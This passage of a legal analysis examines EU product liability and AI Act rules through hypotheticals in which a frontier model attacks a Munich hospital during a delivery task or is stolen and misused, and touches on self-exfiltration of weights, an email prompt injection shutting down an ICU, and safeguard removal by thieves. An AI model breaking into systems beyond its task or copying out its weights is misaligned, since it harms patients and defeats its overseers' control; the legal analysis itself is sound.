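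Under the development risk defence, a developer is not liable if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The test is based on the most advanced accessible knowledge, not on what the developer itself knew. A developer could not use the defence just because it had never read the research on reward hacking.

The defence seems well suited to frontier AI, whose behaviour is hard to predict, but its success depends heavily on how generally the court describes the danger, as with foreseeability in negligence. If the defect is a tendency to break into computers while pursuing an unrelated goal, a developer can hardly call it undiscoverable after July 2026. The relevant period also includes the time the product is under the manufacturer's control, so a discovery made after release can defeat the defence if the developer is still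 running the model at that point.

Member states can choose whether companies may avoid liability by showing that a defect was undetectable. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025) lists Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and six other countries that have chosen to keep this defence. Finland's draft law leaves it out, so a developer would have to compensate people harmed by a defect in its model even if no scientist could have detected it.

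### National laws in December 2026

Member states must adopt their new laws by 9 December. By about August, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Germany followed on 27 October. Several others are likely to be late. Ireland had not published a draft by 4 December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Austria finished consulting on a draft in November, but its government had not put a bill before parliament by 4 December, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026).

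If a member state misses the deadline for implementing the directive, a victim generally cannot rely on the directive itself to sue a private company. National courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, which may be enough to treat software as a product, but they cannot rewrite a statute that clearly conflicts with it. The victim might then have to sue the state. In *Francovich v. Italy* (1991), the EU's Court of Justice held that Italy could owe workers compensation because it had failed to implement a directive protecting their wages when an employer went bankrupt.

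The national laws will also differ slightly. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) reports that Finland and Sweden have dropped the requirement that difficulties be "excessive" before the easier standard of proof applies. That would help victims, but Reed Smith doubts whether the directive allows it. Northern Ireland must also adopt the directive under post-Brexit arrangements. In the rest of the United Kingdom, the Law Commission has only proposed treating software and AI as products, and its consultation runs until January 2027.

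### The hospital attack in Germany

Suppose the hospital in the test case is in Munich. In version A, a freight company asks a model released in January 2027 to rearrange deliveries, and the model attacks the hospital. The families of the 12 dead have a strong claim against the developer. An attack on a hospital during a delivery task looks like an obvious malfunction, so the court should presume a defect. The families would still have to show that this developer's model carried out the attack, but deaths are a typical result of disabling a hospital's systems.

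The hospital's mistakes would not reduce what the families receive. The directive lets a court reduce compensation for the injured person's fault, but not for the fault of a third party such as the hospital. The developer could try to recover part of the money from the hospital under German law.

The hospital cannot recover any of its $700 million in damage under the directive because it is not a natural person. It would have to prove carelessness under ordinary German tort law, which protects property but generally not purely financial interests. If each family received a hypothetical average of $500,000, the developer would owe $6 million under the directive, less than 1 percent of the hospital's loss. A8833 would make the developer liable for both the families' losses and the hospital's.

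If the developer is American, the families can also sue its importer or authorised representative in the EU. The representative may be a small firm with little money. The German parliament has asked the government to consider compulsory insurance for representatives and a compensation fund paid for by industry, neither of which the directive requires.

The outcome changes if the model escapes during testing, before its release. A manufacturer is exempt if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service (used it commercially in the EU). The exemption would probably not cover a developer that was already using the model for paid work in its Munich office. If the developer had only tested the model in California, it would probably be exempt, and the families would have only an ordinary negligence claim.

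A company like Hugging Face would have no claim under the directive after a similar intrusion. It is not a natural person, it used its machines and data for business, and most of the agents ran on an unreleased model. An individual could claim compensation if a released model erased his hobby dataset, but not if it only copied the data.

### Stolen weights and the market requirement

The directive appears at first to help the families in version B, where a criminal group attacks the hospital with a stolen model. Courts must take safety-relevant cybersecurity requirements into account when judging whether a product is defective. A third party's act cannot reduce the manufacturer's liability if a defect also caused the damage. The recitals give the example of someone exploiting a security flaw in a product, and Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) concludes that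 such hacking does not reduce liability.

That rule fits cases where a hacker takes over a product while its owner is using it. If criminals hid instructions in an email that made a hospital's scheduling agent shut down the intensive care unit, the agent's vulnerability could make it defective, and the developer could not avoid liability by blaming the criminals. In version B, the criminals instead exploit a weakness in the developer's storage to steal the model.

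If the gang steals an unreleased model, the developer is very probably exempt because it never placed the model on the market. The recitals mention a product that someone else caused to leave the manufacturing process against the manufacturer's will. The EU's Court of Justice read the 1985 exemption in the same way in *Veedfald* (2001), a case about a defective fluid that a Danish hospital had prepared for a kidney transplant. The exemption has no exception for bad security, so it covers a developer that left the weights on an open server as well as one that lost them to a foreign intelligence service.

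The case is harder to decide if the stolen copy is of a model that had already been released. The families could argue that the model is a single product, which the developer placed on the market when it first gave Europeans access through the cloud. The developer would answer that customers could send the model questions but never received its weights. In *O'Byrne v. Sanofi Pasteur* (2006), the Court of Justice held that a manufacturer puts a product into circulation when it enters the marketing process in the form offered to the public. A car stolen from the factory was never sold, even if thousands of identical cars were. The developer has the better argument, though the comparison with cars is imperfect because cloud software isn't sold as separate items.

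The families would face other obstacles even if they won on that point. The developer could argue that the model was safe and only the building or server where it was stored was insecure. If the thieves retrained the model to stop refusing requests, the developer could also argue that the defect arose after release. The exception for software within the developer's control would not help the families, because the developer cannot update a stolen copy. The families could reply that the original was defective because its safeguards were so easy to remove, but a court might doubt that the public expects safeguards to survive a theft.

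The directive leaves claims based on fault to national law, so the families could still sue over careless security, as in the American theft cases. European countries' rules on stolen vehicles differ. In 1941, France's highest court held that a car's owner was no longer strictly liable as its keeper after a thief had taken it and killed a postman with it. Germany's road traffic law keeps the owner liable alongside the thief if the owner's fault made the theft possible. A legislature could adopt the German rule for model weights, so that a developer would have to pay for a thief's attack only if its poor security had made the theft possible.

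### Security and incident reports under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is meant to prevent such disasters rather than compensate for them. In *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*, Micallef Grimaud (2026) describes this as a reversal of Europe's earlier focus on liability. The Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Developers must test these models, reduce their systemic risks, protect the models and their physical infrastructure against cyberattacks, and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these developers.

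The voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can comply. Signatories must assess the risks of losing control of a model, weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They must state which attackers, including insiders, their security should stop, and they must protect against a model copying out its own weights. These protections must last until the developer publishes or securely deletes the weights. A model weaker than one that anyone can download is exempt. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the code, but Meta refused.

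Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers that intentionally or negligently break these rules. The maximum fine is 3 percent of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with €20 billion in turnover could owe up to €600 million, compared with $1 million per violation under California's SB 53. Victims don't receive any of the fine under either law.

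It is less clear whether a developer must report a theft that has not yet hurt anybody. The act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, violation of EU rules protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Secretly copying a model's weights does not obviously lead to any of these. The Code of Practice nevertheless treats a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft or self-exfiltration of weights, as a separate kind of incident. Signatories have five days to report one, compared with two for disruption of critical infrastructure and ten for a death.

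The narrow reading fits the text better, because the definition requires an incident that "leads to" harm, not one that might, and a voluntary code cannot widen a statute. Supporters of the wider reading can point to the word "indirectly" and to the purpose of the reports, since officials can do more about a theft before the attack. A company that had not signed the code would therefore have a reasonable legal argument for not reporting a theft that had caused no harm, though the Commission could still fine it for the poor security that made the theft possible.

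The Hugging Face intrusion raises the same question. It probably did not cause the level of harm in the act's definition, but a serious cyberattack is reportable under the code. The act's duties mainly cover models on the EU market, which would exclude the research model. That exclusion would not apply to the few agents that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol if OpenAI offered that model in Europe.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act may fill part of the gap. Legal 500's *EU Legislation Roundup* (2026) reports that, since 11 September, manufacturers of products with digital elements have had to give an early warning within 24 hours of discovering an actively exploited vulnerability or a severe security incident. This duty applies even if no one has been injured. But the law concerns the security of products, so a theft from a research server might fall outside it.

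A breach of the AI Act could also help victims in court. The families in version A could argue that the developer skipped a mandatory safety test, and ask the court to presume a defect. The developer would reply, as it could under the American reporting laws, that the rules are meant to prevent much larger disasters.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022 the Commission proposed a second directive, the AI Liability Directive, for victims who have to prove fault, such as companies. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems, a category in the AI Act that includes some systems used in hiring and education. If a defendant refused, the court would have presumed that it had breached its duty of care.

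The proposal would also have required courts to presume that the defendant's breach of duty caused the AI's output, unless the defendant disproved it. First, a claimant would have had to prove that the defendant broke a duty meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred, that the breach was reasonably likely to have influenced the output, and that the output caused the damage. For systems outside the high-risk category, the presumption would have applied only if the link between the breach and the output was excessively difficult to prove.

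In version A, this presumption could have helped the hospital. Even if the hospital proved that the developer had skipped a required safety test, it would have trouble showing that the test would have revealed the tendency that led to the attack. The presumption would have shifted that problem to the developer. But the hospital would have had to prove carelessness first, and national law would still have decided which losses it could recover.

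The proposal would have helped the hospital much less in version B. Careless storage lets a thief take a model, but it does not obviously influence what the model does for the thief. The hospital could argue that there would have been no output without the theft, but the proposal was written for faults in how companies build and use AI, not how they guard it.

The Commission formally withdrew the proposal in the second half of 2025, during a wider effort to reduce regulation. Companies that lose property to an AI model must therefore rely on each country's ordinary fault rules, without the disclosure orders and presumptions that individuals have under the Product Liability Directive.
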